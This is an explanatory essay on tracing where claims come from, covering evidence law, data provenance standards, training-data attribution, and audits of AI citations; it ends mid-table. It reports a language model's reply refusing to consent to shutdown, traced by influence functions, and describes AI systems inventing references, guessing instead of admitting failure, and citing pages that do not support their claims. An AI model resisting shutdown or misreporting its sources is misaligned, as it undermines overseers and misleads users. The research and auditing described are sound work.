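The US *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) treat whether a document is genuine separately from whether a court may rely on what it states. Under Rule 901, which covers authentication, a party who offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. For a public record, that might be evidence that it came from the office that keeps such records. For a machine's output, it might be a description of the process and evidence that the process gives accurate results. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has discussed a stricter test for suspected deepfakes, under which the party would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

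Under Rule 902, official publications and newspapers need no outside proof that they are genuine. But authentication only establishes that the newspaper printed "Crack shuts bridge", not that the bridge was shut.

That question falls under the hearsay rule. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it. One of the many exceptions covers business records made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that such a person supplied. Another covers a public office's records of its own activities and of matters it had a legal duty to observe and report. Under both exceptions, the opposing party can still keep a record out by showing that it is untrustworthy.

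Documents often contain one person's statement inside another's. The commentary in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* gives the example of a nurse's note of what a patient said. The state rule, which closely follows the federal one, allows a court to admit such a note only if both statements qualify. The patient's words might qualify as a statement made for medical treatment, and the nurse's as a record the hospital routinely keeps.

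Suppose a café owner beside the bridge has insurance that pays out if a structural fault closes the road. When the insurer refuses to pay, the owner offers the newspaper article as evidence in federal court. The inspector's measurement probably fits the hearsay exception for public records, and so does the agency's account of its own decision. The newspaper's statement fits no obvious exception, so the court would probably exclude the article even though everything behind it qualifies. Rule 807 allows some other trustworthy hearsay, but only if it is stronger evidence on the point than anything else the party can reasonably obtain. Because the owner can obtain the agency's report, the rules favor going back to that earlier source, much as Locke would have wanted.

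However, hearsay rules do not consider how many links a chain has. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, which is identical to the federal rule, holds that if every level qualifies, the guarantee of trustworthiness is as great as for a single level. But two links that are each 95% reliable make a chain that is only about 90% reliable. The commentary is defensible as a rule about what a jury may hear, because the jury can still give a long chain less weight, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone should believe the testimony.

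Federal courts have also moved away from suspicion of copies. They admit a duplicate, such as a photocopy, as readily as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make admitting the duplicate unfair. Photocopiers are the kind of link Hume had in mind, uniform and very accurate. Under Rule 1006, a party may use a summary to prove the content of records too bulky to examine conveniently in court, but must let the other parties examine the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place. An AI answer drawn from twenty web pages is a similar summary, and its readers have the same reason to want access to the pages.

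US courts have not settled how to treat the AI system itself. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee has drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. If a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, the AI output would have to meet them too. The party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and decided to study it further rather than recommend it.

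According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a party could show how developers trained it and use validation studies to establish that it makes few errors. That would test only the last link in the chain, the system itself. Even if a program repeats newspapers perfectly, the headline "Crack shuts bridge" is still a person's out-of-court statement and would presumably need its own hearsay exception.

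### How computer scientists record a chain

Courts usually reconstruct a chain of custody after a dispute has begun, but computer scientists have tried to record it as it forms because the information is easy to lose. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, warned that provenance typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases.

*Why and Where*, by Buneman and co-authors, distinguishes two kinds of provenance for the result of a database query. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists. Where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted the data. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the difference with an online travel site that keeps one table of agencies and another of tours. A query finds the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one line of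 the result is "BayTours, 415-1200".

The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell in the table of agencies. The why-provenance of the whole line consists of two sets of rows, each sufficient to produce it. Both sets contain BayTours' entry in the table of agencies, but one also contains its boat tour in Santa Cruz and the other its boat tour in Monterey. If BayTours cancels the Santa Cruz tour, the line stays in the result. If the phone number is wrong, someone has to correct it in the table of agencies.

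Cheney and co-authors also show that two queries can always return the same result yet differ in where-provenance, because one copies the agency's name from the table of agencies and the other from the table of tours. Nobody could tell which table was used by looking at the result. AI answers have the same problem, since a system can write the same sentence from the agency's report or from the newspaper.

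A link beside an AI answer is closer to where-provenance, since it shows the reader where to find the claim. Readers may mistake it for why-provenance and assume that the answer would have been different without that page. A database can compute both kinds because a query is an exact rule for turning stored data into a result, but a language model has no explicit rule that would show which pages a sentence needed. Even a complete list of sufficient sources would not show whether they were independent, because two articles based on one press release could each be sufficient.

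PROV-DM, the web standard for describing provenance, covers documents and people as well as database rows. Moreau and Missier define entities, activities, agents and the relations between them. For example, an activity uses one entity and generates another, and one agent can act on behalf of another. Derivation has two special forms besides the primary-source relation. A revision keeps substantial content from the original, and a quotation copies some or all of it. Marking quotations separately is useful because a program can check one by comparing the texts character by character, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

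Here is a record for the bridge answer in the standard's own notation. The prefix "ex:" marks names invented for the example.

```
agent(ex:inspector, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:agency,    [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ex:newspaper, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(ex:ai-system, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:inspector, ex:agency)

entity(ex:note,    [ex:date="2 March"])
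entity(ex:report,  [ex:date="4 March"])
entity(ex:release, [ex:date="5 March"])
entity(ex:article, [ex:date="6 March"])
entity(ex:answer,  [ex:date="20 April"])

wasAttributedTo(ex:note,    ex:inspector)
wasAttributedTo(ex:report,  ex:agency)
wasAttributedTo(ex:release, ex:agency)
wasAttributedTo(ex:article, ex:newspaper)
wasAttributedTo(ex:answer,  ex:ai-system)

wasDerivedFrom(ex:report,  ex:note,
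               [ex:change="added closure of eastbound lane"])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:release, ex:report,
               [ex:change="cut error margin, growth, lane"])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:article, ex:release,
               [ex:change="cut 'part of'"])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer,  ex:article,
               [ex:change="cut date and agency"])

activity(ex:answering)
used(ex:answering, ex:article, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answer, ex:answering, -)

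entity(ex:claim1, [ex:text="There is a crack"])
entity(ex:claim2, [ex:text="The bridge is closed"])
entity(ex:claim3, [ex:text="The crack is the reason"])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim1, ex:note,
               [prov:type='prov:PrimarySource'])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim2, ex:report,
               [prov:type='prov:PrimarySource'])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim3, ex:report,
               [prov:type='prov:PrimarySource'])
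```

The last part traces the answer's three claims separately, which links between whole documents could not do. The "ex:change" notes are also an addition to the standard, which lets people add their own details but has no special field in its revision and quotation relations for what an editor altered.

Some lines of this record are much easier to establish than others. A software log can prove that the system used the article, meaning that it fetched the article and gave it to the model. It is harder to prove that the answer derives from the article, because the model could have written the same sentence without it. Use alone does not establish derivation, and Moreau and Missier leave open what would. A company that turns its log of fetched pages into a list of derivations therefore claims more than the log shows.

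People can also write false records. The standard allows for this by treating a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, as an entity with its own author and date. A reader can then ask who wrote the record and give the agency's account of its release more weight than a stranger's. Signed content credentials make later tampering with the record easier to detect, but they do not show that its statements are true.

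### What the record for an AI answer needs

A record can help justify a belief by giving someone good reason to think the claim is true. It can also support an audit, in which someone traces a mistake to the link that introduced it. The table lists what a record for an AI answer should contain and which of these two purposes each item serves.

| The record should contain | In the bridge case | Purpose |
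|---|---|---|
| An identified original source for each claim, with a date | The inspector on 2 March for the crack; the agency on 4 March for the closure and its reason | Justification |
| A passage the reader can reach | The paragraph of the agency's report about the eastbound lane | Justification |
| What each step changed | "Eastbound" disappeared, then "part of", then the date | Justification if the change affects the reader's question; otherwise audit |
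| Whether corroborating sources are independent | Two newspapers may both have rewritten one press release | Justification if the answer relies on their agreement; otherwise audit |
| Each intermediate step | The report, the release, the article and the AI system | Audit, unless nobody can reach the original |

The original source comes first because of Locke's ceiling. A claim that began as a rumour on a local forum is no more reliable than that rumour, however well the later links work. The date belongs with the source because an accurate report of a closure on 4 March is weak evidence of whether the closure is still in place on 20 April.

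The citation has to identify the passage precisely enough for someone to find the words. A link to the front page of a 90-page report leads to the source, but few people would find the sentence about the lane. Whoever does the checking, whether the reader or someone better placed, has to be able to get to the text.

Which changes matter depends on the question. When the press officer cuts the crack's length, an engineer loses useful information but a commuter doesn't. Cutting "eastbound" affects every driver heading west. A record that marks all edits alike would make that cut hard to spot among corrected commas, so a useful record highlights changes of scope, date and certainty.

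Readers need to know the intermediate steps less often than the phrase "chain of custody" suggests. A reader who opens the agency's report and finds that it supports the answer doesn't need to know that a newspaper came in between. But if the agency never published its report, the reader depends on the newspaper's version and has to judge how reliably the press officer and the reporter passed the claim on.

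Search queries, the model version and the exact time of each fetch are useful only for audits. They would help the AI company find out why its system used the newspaper instead of the agency's report, but they give a driver no further reason to believe that the bridge is closed.

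## Tracing an answer the model gives from memory

When a model answers from memory, the company has no search queries or fetched pages to log. To find out where "The bridge is closed because of a crack" came from, someone has to work backwards from the model and its training text, and the training process makes that difficult.

Training adjusts the same parameters for every document, and the adjustments add up. Suppose raising one parameter makes the word "crack" more likely after "closed because of a". An article about the bridge raises the parameter by 0.03, a story about a flooded road lowers it by 0.01, and a manual on steel girders raises it by 0.02. The model keeps only the total, 0.04. Many other combinations of documents could have produced the same total, and the same parameter also affects what the model writes about cracked ribs and vases.

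A developer could try to save each document's contribution, but the files would be very large. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) calculated how each of 365 million passages would change the parameters of a finished model. The compressed results took up 87 terabytes, while the model's 8 billion parameters would fit in 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

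Researchers therefore either search the training text for the answer's words or estimate how much each document affected the answer.

### Searching the training text for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool searches the full training data of one OLMo model, about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

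Reading all the training text for every question would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up "closed because of a crack in the girder", the program finds where that phrase would fall in the list. If the exact phrase isn't there, one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it of any entry, perhaps "closed because of a crack in the ceiling". One lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting word, and the program runs the lookups for all starting words in parallel.

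The tool discards any match that runs past the end of a sentence, cuts a word in half or sits inside a longer match. It scores each remaining match by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. If "of" makes up 1 token in 40 and "the" 1 in 20, "of the" scores 1 in 800, while two words that each make up one token in a million score one in a trillion. Long phrases and rare words score lowest, so the tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches as the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. For each match it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. Liu and colleagues timed the matching and fetching on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, and it took 4.46 seconds on average.

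In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the phrase and shows training documents that contain it, usually with the address of the original web page, so the user can judge the source. But they warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

In the bridge answer, for example, the words "closed because of a crack" might match a notice about a swimming pool or a scene in a novel. They might also match a letter in which an engineer denies the claim: "It is false that the bridge is closed because of a crack." Even if the tool finds a news report that makes exactly the same claim, the model may have learned the phrase from many other pages.

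Searching for exact words can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Similarly, if the agency's report on the bridge described "a fracture in a girder" and the model wrote "a crack in a beam", the tool would have little to match.

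### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions, an idea from the statistics of the 1970s, avoid the problem of wording. They estimate how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a document. Developers could find out exactly by retraining the model with the extra copy, but they would have to do so once for every document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use this formula instead:

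```
influence of z on f  =  − ∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The training document |
| θ* | The model's parameters after training |
| f | The quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the words "because of a crack" |
| L(z, θ*) | The loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts the document |
| ∇ | The gradient, a list of how fast a quantity rises as each parameter rises |
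| H | The Hessian, a square table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of that table |
| ᵀ | An instruction to turn the list on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which to move the parameters to predict the document better. The inverse Hessian adjusts this movement so that the parameters move least in directions that would most worsen predictions of the other training documents. The first term converts the movement into a change in the answer. Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of one extra copy.

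For example, suppose a much smaller model has one parameter, its estimate of the crack's length, and is trained on 99 measurements that average 14 centimetres. If the loss is half the squared error, the best estimate is the average and H equals 1. Someone now adds a measurement of 19 centimetres. The gradient of its loss is 14 − 19 = −5, so its influence on the estimate is 5. Dividing by 99 gives a predicted rise of 0.0505 centimetres, and the actual rise is 0.05.

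The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to work with directly. The researchers replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. They also considered only some of the layers, searched only a fraction of the training text, and analysed the models before the further training that turns them into chatbots.

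With these changes, the score estimates how the finished model would shift if someone trained it further on the document while penalising any move away from its current parameters and predictions. This may differ from the effect the document had when the model first learned from it months earlier.

In one test, Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind its computer, Hal. The next was about a man stranded in the desert, face to face with a snake. Such stories could have shaped the reply, but neither is testimony that the reply is true. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages, so even a perfect list of them would rarely identify a single witness.

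### Looking for documents that state the fact

In fact tracing, researchers test these methods on simple facts, such as the country a college is in, and check whether the documents a method ranks highest state the fact. In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with their own influence method, TrackStar, on 5,415 facts and all 365 million passages their model had learned from. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar.

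The researchers then gave the model one extra training step on each passage the methods had found. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. So the passages that stated the fact were often not the ones that affected the model most. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was a biography of a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may simply have associated the name with Ethiopia, without having learned anything about Shumye.

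*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the gap. The researchers trained a model on invented facts, so only the documents they had written could be the source. An influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when a single document stated each fact, but it found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when 50 differently worded ones did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

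Yu and colleagues blame the way these methods score a document. The methods average over all the document's tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual gradient also includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. This factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with 50 per cent probability but only 0.01 for one predicted with 99 per cent, so the words that state a well-learned fact hardly count. When the researchers removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents that the methods found rose by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

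The correction also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents with the highest corrected TRAK scores and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when they used the original scores to choose the documents. This is good evidence that the corrected scores identify documents that the model's answers depend on, but the tests cover only short answers and small training sets.

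BM25 performed well throughout the tests with invented facts, as it had in *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods. In the *DATE-LM* tests on one small model, BM25 ranked 78 per cent of the supporting examples among its first 50 results, compared with 23 per cent for the best gradient-based method. Keyword search does well because a document that states a fact usually names the people or places involved. However, it doesn't examine the model, so it can't show whether the model learned the fact from that document.

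In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, although the retraining should have removed those facts. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact that the models did lose, only 19 per cent mentioned both halves, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some were little more than datelines, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

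These models were tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues found that influential documents were more likely to state the fact as models grew. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which, even for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

### Who can run a trace

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides a free, open-source library that includes TrackStar and several other influence methods. But these methods need both the model's parameters and its training text, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots publish neither. Many open-weight models are released without their training text. Searching for matching words requires only the text, so any company could offer something like OLMoTrace for its own models, although outsiders couldn't confirm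 that the index was complete. Liu and colleagues point out that such a tool makes copyrighted and personal material in the training data easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer one.

A reader who asks a closed model about the bridge therefore can't trace the answer, but can search the web for the agency's notice. That search is a separate investigation, because the model's answer may not have come from the notice. This doesn't matter to the haulier, who needs only a current notice. Tracing training data is more useful for audits, for instance when a developer wants to know why a model keeps repeating a false claim.

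### References that lead nowhere

An answer from memory can also appear to give its source by naming a report, a study or a court case. This is more helpful than a vague appeal to "experts" because the reader can look it up, but the model produces the name from memory, like the rest of the answer.

References follow a predictable pattern. After a claim about heart disease, a plausible reference includes a heart researcher's surname, a title full of cardiology terms and the name of a cardiology journal. If thousands of documents cite the same paper, its real details are also the most likely text to come next. If only a few do, the model may follow the general pattern instead and combine real authors with a title that nobody published. Identification numbers are especially hard to get right because a paper's subject doesn't predict them. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that models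 made the most mistakes in authors and DOIs, the codes that identify papers online. When the researchers asked for a list of references, accuracy was highest for the first two and then fell sharply.

The two lawyers in Magnus's example of invented citations were acting in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. Their research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so they turned to ChatGPT for precedents. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing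 law.'" In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge named as an author of an invented decision.

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, mainly records cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. According to Hicks, most involve people representing themselves. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had reached 117, on pace for about 200. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. Some of the latest decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, and the database can't include fake cases that no court noticed. It also gives no error rate,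 because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI.

Invented references have entered academic work too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cite at least one work that doesn't exist. Such counts are easy to get wrong. The first version of another audit reported that 17 per cent of the references in 50 surveys of AI research were fake. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), puts the figure at about 0.14 per cent and attributes the original result to errors in extracting and classifying the references.

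### How often models invent references

The rate depends heavily on whether the model can search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search. It removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages, asked the models to supply it, and looked up the resulting titles in four indexes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested systems with search. It counted a link as invented if the link didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot, which may search automatically, on orthopaedic guidelines.

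| Test | Search | What counts as invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, all 26 models | Off | Paper not in any of four indexes | 55.4% of responses |
| Same test, five models released in 2026 | Off | Paper not in any of four indexes | 35.3% of responses |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Default settings | Fabricated reference | 7.1% of references |
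| Rao and colleagues, eight models with search | On | Dead link with no archived copy | 4.8% of links |
| Same test, two "deep research" agents, which write long reports | On | Dead link with no archived copy | 10.7% of links |

The rows are not directly comparable, since a missing paper and a dead link are different failures. The tests without search were also demanding. Topaz and colleagues required a complete reference, and they chose 50 of the 69 passages because the published versions had contained fake references, though adjusting for the mix of passages made little difference. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never copied would count as invented.

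In the tests without search, fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 per cent across models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1 per cent of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Declining is often the best response available to a model without search, because a reader with no reference knows they still have to find one.

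Many references to real papers were wrong in other ways. When the title and an identification number both pointed to the same real paper, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7 per cent of the time. Typically the model got the first author right and invented the others. A reader could still find such a paper by its title. Recovering the right paper is harder when the title and number point to different papers, as when one model gave the correct title of a heart study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

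Newer models can produce more fake references even if each reference is no more likely to be fake. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from three families on mathematics problems, giving none of them internet access. The 2026 models cited far more works, so a user would see more invented ones in each answer. The paper suggests that developers had trained these models to search for and cite sources, and that the models kept citing when they had no search tool.

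Turning search on helps because the system can copy a web address instead of composing one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that at most about 5 per cent of the links in answers from systems with search came from the model's memory rather than from search results. But *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that models often located the right paper and then wrote the reference from memory instead of copying the details they had retrieved. They got 92.7 per cent of the details right for popular papers but 65.0 per cent for papers published after their training data ended.

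Software can catch many invented links before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, looks for an archived copy. With this tool, the share of broken links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent, and the other two models also ended below 1 per cent. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing links that it had already flagged as broken. The tool checks only that a page exists, so a link that passes may still not support the claim beside it.

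## Whether the cited page supports the claim

A citation supports a statement only if the cited page, read on its own, backs up the statement. In a retrieval-based system, that depends on what the system does between receiving the question and showing the link.

### From the question to the citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. It answers questions from Wikipedia using Command R+, a language model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The researchers first split the articles into passages of 100 tokens and put the article's title in front of each. For each question, the BM25 formula picks the 30 passages whose words best match the question's, another program re-ranks them, and the top five go to Command R+ along with the question. Command R+ then predicts which of the five are relevant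 and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations.

Commercial systems often begin by rewriting the question as search queries, and this step can lead them to pages that don't support the answer. Suppose a driver asks on 20 April, "Can I drive west over the bridge today?" A query such as "bridge closure crack" drops both the direction and the date, so the search may return accurate pages that answer a different question.

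Cutting a document every 100 tokens can also separate a statement from the words that limit it. One passage of the agency's report might announce a bridge closure, while the next explains that it affects only the eastbound lane. If the model receives only the first passage, its answer will probably describe the whole bridge as closed and cite a report that contradicts it.

The model may add something from memory, for example that repairs of this kind take several months. It may also combine two passages into a claim that neither makes. If one mentions a crack and the other a closure, the model can write that the crack caused the closure.

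The system may still put a link on the wrong sentence, or put one link at the end of a paragraph when the page supports only the last sentence.

Systems also differ in when they attach citations. Some write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Others read pages before writing the answer, but then run a separate search for pages to cite, which may not be the pages they read. With both methods, the link cannot show where the statement came from. Systems that write citations along with the text, such as Command R+, may cite the actual source, but Wallat and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed.

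### Testing and measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Hannah Rashkin and co-authors, 2023) sets out the standard test of support. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this page, [statement]." The page has to support the whole statement, and the reader has to be able to tell from the context what the statement means, including which bridge and which day it refers to.

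On 6 March, the sentence "The bridge is closed because of a crack" would pass this test if it cited the newspaper article, even though the westbound lane was open. The test checks whether the cited page supports the claim, and the newspaper reported that the bridge was shut. On 20 April, the same sentence should fail because the article is out of date, but a judge who overlooks the dates would still pass it.

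*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) proposes two measures for scoring whole answers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer with five statements and eight citations.

| Statement | Cited pages that support it | Cited pages that do not |
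|---|---|---|
| An inspector found a crack in the bridge. | Agency's report; press release | None |
| Only the eastbound lane is closed. | Agency's report | Newspaper article |
| The crack is 14 centimetres long. | Agency's report | None |
| The lane will stay closed until engineers repair the girder. | Agency's report; agency's traffic page | None |
| Repairs will take six weeks. | None | Newspaper article |

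The citations support four of the five statements, so recall is 80 per cent. Six of the eight citations support their statement, so precision is 75 per cent.

A system can raise its precision score without helping the reader. If it removed the link from the statement about six weeks, precision would rise to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Recall would stay at 80 per cent, because a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. The reader would still have no evidence about how long the repairs will take.

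Neither measure accounts for which statement the reader cares about. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The system's precision could be perfect even though it attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to the answer, "three months".

Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge whether the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat supported the text. On average, 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). These figures are now only of historical interest, because Neeva closed its search engine in 2023 and the other companies have since replaced their models.

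### What recent audits found

Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* that AI Overviews include links to web content that supports the information they present. Two groups of university researchers tested this claim in 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected summaries for popular searches and found that about one claim in nine lacked support. This figure was widely reported, including by Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, for the psychology news site PsyPost. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested AI Overviews on health questions.

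Two audits from 2025 covered a wider range of systems. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports on a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

| Audit | Systems | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
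| Columbia Journalism Review | Eight AI search tools, March 2025 | 1,600 requests to identify a news article | Comparison with the real article | Tools often guessed wrongly instead of declining |
| BBC/EBU | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May and June 2025 | 2,709 answers to news questions | Journalists | 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | 98,020 claims | A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
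| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements about health | A smaller model called HallOumi | 52.9% of statements unsupported, or about 43% after correction |

The last column doesn't show a trend, because the Tow Center tested whether tools could identify an article from an excerpt, not how often a cited page supports a claim. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of admitting failure, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. That is a serious fault in a tool that is supposed to find sources.

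The BBC and EBU study did examine support, but it scored whole answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant and rated the replies. An answer could have a significant sourcing problem because a cited page didn't contain the claim, or because the assistant credited the wrong organisation or gave no source. One bad citation could be enough, so the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem will be higher than the share of statements at fault. For example, if answers make ten statements each, and every statement independently has a 4 per cent chance of being unsupported, about a third of the answers will contain at least one unsupported statement.

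Gemini also raises the average considerably. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18 per cent. In 42 per cent of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. It also tended to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other sites or to nothing. The broadcasters may have encouraged such phrases by starting each question with a request to use their own material where possible. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material.

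Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the *Tagesschau* page it cited contains no such description. Many of the figures ChatGPT gave on Chinese exports appear in neither of its two sources. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity noted that a Georgian broadcaster's site had no information on the subject, but still concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything.

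The raters had an interest in the outcome, since broadcasters lose visitors to AI assistants and some are in court with AI companies. Their criticisms of tone and context are therefore open to doubt, but anyone can check whether a number appears on a page. The results are also for free products from mid-2025. When the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent within a year. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026, after the companies had replaced the models tested.

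### One claim in nine, or one in two?

Xu et al. and Agnoli et al. studied the same product five months apart, but one group found 11 per cent of claims unsupported and the other found about half.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. They used Grok to split each overview into single facts, about 13 on average. Grok compared each fact with the full text of every page the overview cited, then gave the fact one of five labels.

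| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
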